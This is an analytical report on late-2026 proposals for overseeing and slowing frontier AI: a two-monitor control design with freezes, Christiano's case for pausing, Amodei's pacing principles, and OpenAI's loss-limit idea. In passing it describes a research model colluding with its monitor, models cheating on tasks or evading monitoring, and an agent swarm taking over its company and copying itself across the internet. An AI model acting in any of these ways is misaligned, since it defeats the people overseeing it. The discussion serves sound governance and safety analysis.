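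| Second monitor, which must approve all non-routine actions and samples the rest | A model from another developer | It freezes the run and reports to an outside panel |
| Release from a freeze | A person on the outside panel | The run stays frozen, and nobody in the company can restart it |
| A tamper-evident record, with a copy outside the company | The gateway | The research model cannot hide what it did |
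| Approval of each successor model | A person | The company cannot create or promote the successor |

The outside panel would report to a new government body and could bypass the company's board. The structure would also include internal and external auditors, another monitor, a team for escalated cases, and whistleblower protections.

In this design, the threshold applies to individual actions. For example, changing the evaluations for the next model counts as hard to reverse, regardless of how fast the company is moving or how much of its code AI writes. AI designed no useful evaluations in a METR test, which suggests that people have good reason to keep that decision for now.

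Ginns and colleagues tested their design on five theoretical incidents, each based on something AI systems had already done in experiments. The design stopped three of them before they took effect. That is encouraging for a first attempt, but the test was done on paper, and they ran it themselves.

The second monitor is there because a model from the same developer may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If the second also misses 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If it misses half of the actions the first missed, 5% get past both.

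Those figures apply only to actions that people have marked as non-routine. If the second monitor samples one routine action in 20, about 9.5% of the harmful actions that researchers wrongly mark as routine still get through. Much therefore depends on researchers foreseeing, before a project starts, which of the AI's actions could do harm. This will get harder as the AI chooses more of its own methods.

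The second monitor also creates a commercial problem, because a competitor's model would check Anthropic's most sensitive research as it happened. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers to avoid helping its competitors. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the company would have to be willing or legally required to allow the monitoring, and few companies are likely to volunteer.

Freezes would cause friction too, because automated monitors can impose them instantly but only a person can lift them. If agents take a million actions a day and the monitors wrongly freeze one in 100,000, the panel must resolve ten false alarms a day. The company would soon ask for less sensitive monitors, and the panel might be glad to agree.

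The rule about successors is the easiest part to enforce because an inspector has only one approval to check for each new model. However, a faster pace would leave the approver less time to examine each model.

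## Proposals to slow or pause AI development

Extra reviewers and better tools only delay the point at which humans can no longer keep up with reviewing AI research. If AI's output keeps growing faster than people's understanding of it, people eventually have to slow the work down or approve work they haven't understood.

In September, before METR published its assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough by itself. He wrote that companies also had to improve their models more slowly, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He called this pacing the frontier, by which he meant limiting how fast the most capable models improve without stopping work on them. Mowshowitz said more bluntly that he had not seen any plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds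 it in 2027.

### Christiano's case for pausing now

Paul Christiano wants to go further than pacing. He previously headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and before that led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but spoke to Patel on 16 November as a private citizen.

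When Patel asked how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity within 6 to 12 months, Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. His estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year also assumes that nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these two estimates imply that, if superintelligence arrives within the year, the chance of a takeover in that same year is above 30%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if the field presses ahead as fast as it can, but gave no period for that figure.

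These are one expert's judgements, and "more like 10% than 1%" gives only an order of magnitude, but the argument for pausing early doesn't depend on the exact number. Christiano thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, developers would quite likely lose control of their systems at some point, and that stopping by then would be very costly. If a company held back a dangerous model, someone might steal it or the techniques for building it. The company might also fail to notice that things were going wrong, because its risk assessment and governance are immature. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström 2026) describes the scenario Christiano has in mind, in which a swarm of agents gains control of the company that runs it, copies itself out and spreads through the internet's infrastructure.

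His proposal is narrower than a halt to all AI development. In his November lectures, he said of the companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the interview, he argued for pausing algorithmic progress until companies can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They could presumably keep selling existing models and training larger ones with known methods.

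Even so, this would slow progress drastically. On Cotra's assumptions, growth in training compute accounted for between a third and a half of Anthropic's old pace, and better methods accounted for the rest. If compute kept growing as before but there were no new methods, the company's progress would fall to between a sixth and a quarter of its current pace, which is double the old one.

The condition for ending the pause is less clear. Patel mentions only security in his summary, whereas Mowshowitz writes in his that alignment must be ready too. A company can test its security by hiring people to break in. Alignment has no comparable test, and Christiano doubts that any single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. He thinks better graders and fixes for models that cheat on their tasks will help for a few more generations. After that, the hope is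 that AI will find the solution during the explosion. A pause that waited for a solution to alignment could therefore last far longer than one that waited only for better security.

### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Instead of a pause, he proposes five principles for legislation. In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) says these would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

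| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed third parties, with power to block a release or an internal training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access, on the model of bank supervisors |
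| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

All five would apply inside the company before it releases a model. Parekh points out that the second and fifth together come close to a licence to train. To pace development, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because a company can move past one by making its model safer. An agency would have to measure capability well enough to apply these thresholds, and every trigger for safeguards has this difficulty.

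The speed limit is the newest idea, and Anthropic has adopted a version of it. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may still use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) noted that 14 days is far short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. He said the period may get longer.

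Fourteen days costs Anthropic very little at present, because its researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 20% faster. Then the wait loses

14 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 2.3 days

of work at the new speed, and a 90-day wait would lose 15. The rule would matter much more if AI became able to produce a better successor every few days. Each generation would then have to wait 14 days before working on the next, so there could be at most 26 in a year. With the legal version, there could be four to six. A company might still avoid the wait by making many small updates, none of which counts as advancing the frontier.

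The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly small. He had compared Amodei's first essay to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85 km/h. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement (RSI) from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, a short time to solve a problem that has been open for years.

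Anthropic's other steps are probably bigger sacrifices. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later, and says no safety incident prompted this. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. The company also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei calls these steps experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to drop them.

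*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that few people outside the company have welcomed the legislative plan. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the politics to shift in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. But President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, would still have to sign a bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

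### Slowing down while speeding up

*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an Associated Press story on METR's assessment carried by ABC News, reported Amodei's calls to slow down alongside his company's doubled pace.

The contrast is fair, but METR measured progress since October 2025 and Amodei's first essay came out on 12 September 2026, so most of the acceleration came before he had asked anyone to slow down. His second essay comes closest to a reply. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field so that it can pull other companies towards safer practices, and Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the company has handled this tension imperfectly, but has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He concedes the AP's point more than he answers it, and a lower rate of improvement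 in 2027 would be a better answer.

### OpenAI's limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that companies could share. It uses a number they already track. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text that was not in the training data:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

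where *N* is the number of tokens. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, this number appears as log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, if the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the probability is about half, but he doesn't know what they will be.

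OpenAI measures pretraining loss on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. The data set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

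Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to train models below a given loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The limit would restrict the training of stronger base models. People would decide when the milestone had been met, and the limit would hold regardless of how much of the research AI systems were doing.

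Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve and a list of objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. His figures for four OpenAI models show how much loss leaves out.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
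|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed while capability rose by 22 points, or almost a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's old pace of about 15 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If the companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.90, OpenAI could have trained o3 but not GPT-4.5, which is 12 points less capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little in loss, despite being almost three years apart.

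Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies can also change their measured loss through choices about training and formatting. Loss is even harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If OpenAI splits a passage into 100 tokens and Anthropic splits it into 130, two models that predict the whole passage equally well could have losses of 0.91 and 0.70 per token. Measuring loss per character would remove that particular problem.

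Pachocki had acknowledged several of these weaknesses and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The AI Futures Project still favours his idea. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers it incomplete, because today's base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. The paper also warns of an overhang, in which companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, then use them all at once when it lifted. The methods could also be stolen in the meantime. The paper therefore proposes limiting algorithmic progress too, a position close to Christiano's.

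Kaplan would measure a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI and others. This set of measures is better, but he and Pachocki have not yet agreed on a number at which anyone must stop.

### Pause, speed limit or unilateral restraint

| | Pause on algorithmic research | Speed limit in law | Restraint by one company |
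|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders must check | That nobody is developing better training methods | Which models worked on research, and when | Whether the company kept its own promise |
| American rivals | Must all join | Must all obey | Can catch up |
| China | Can continue its own research, but has less to steal | Can continue unless it agrees to a similar rule | Can continue |
| What people do | Secure the models and work on alignment | Examine each new model before it joins the research | The same, for as long as the company chooses |

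The pause gives people the most time but is the hardest to verify. An inspector can detect a huge training run by its compute use, but researchers can test a new method on a small model, and the most valuable result may be an idea in someone's head. A waiting period is easier to verify because the company's logs should show which model did which work. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's third principle could read those logs. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit capability growth would offer another legal route.

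Without such access, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was holding back. At the rate dprkay read off METR's graph, a six-week delay amounts to about 3 points on Anthropic's index, and two versions of the same model can differ by half that much. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, but disclosed this only on 30 November, in an essay in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A pause can't persuade rivals to hold back at the time if they hear about it some two months later. Parekh noted that the essay specified no government role and no means of enforcement.

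China is a problem for all three. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of it, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. A year's pause could use up all of it. He proposes keeping strict export controls while seeking coordination on safety. Kokotajlo and Erdil, in their debate on Patel's podcast, agreed that the US should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty. These positions conflict, since China regards the controls as hostile.

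Christiano's argument implies that a lead is worth less if China can steal the leading model, because an American company that races ahead without good security is then also helping its rival. This argument seems to me stronger than the usual objection about falling behind when the pause lasts a few months and is spent on security.

### The case against slowing down

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to Trump, made the main political case against safety approvals in August, before either of Amodei's essays on pacing. He said that approvals would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would handicap the US against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). He also thinks that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise. Fortune's writer replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000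 of them. This answers the worry about competition but not the one about China, because San Francisco's restaurants don't compete with restaurants in China.

Sacks has also accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back its competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. He fears that such rules could lead to a ban on open models, which are much cheaper for organisations to use and build on. Others see the company's warnings as marketing. Amodei's plan exempts companies well behind the frontier, which weakens the accusation of regulatory capture. The accusation still has some basis, because a company with a large safety staff would find it easier to satisfy the agency than a newcomer that had just caught up.

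Another objection is that it is too early to pause. In the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, one argument against pausing immediately was that people "still won't understand what's at stake". A pause that the public doesn't understand may not last once it starts to hurt the economy. For anyone who shares Erdil's forecast, slowing down now also gives up medical and scientific progress to guard against something that probably won't happen for years.

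Some people also fear that AI development, once stopped, might never restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) finds this hard to believe, because a technology as valuable as its supporters expect would not be forgotten. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks regulating too much would do very little harm compared with regulating too little. She is probably right that development would restart after a pause of a year or two, but the harm from the delay itself is harder to dismiss. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later.
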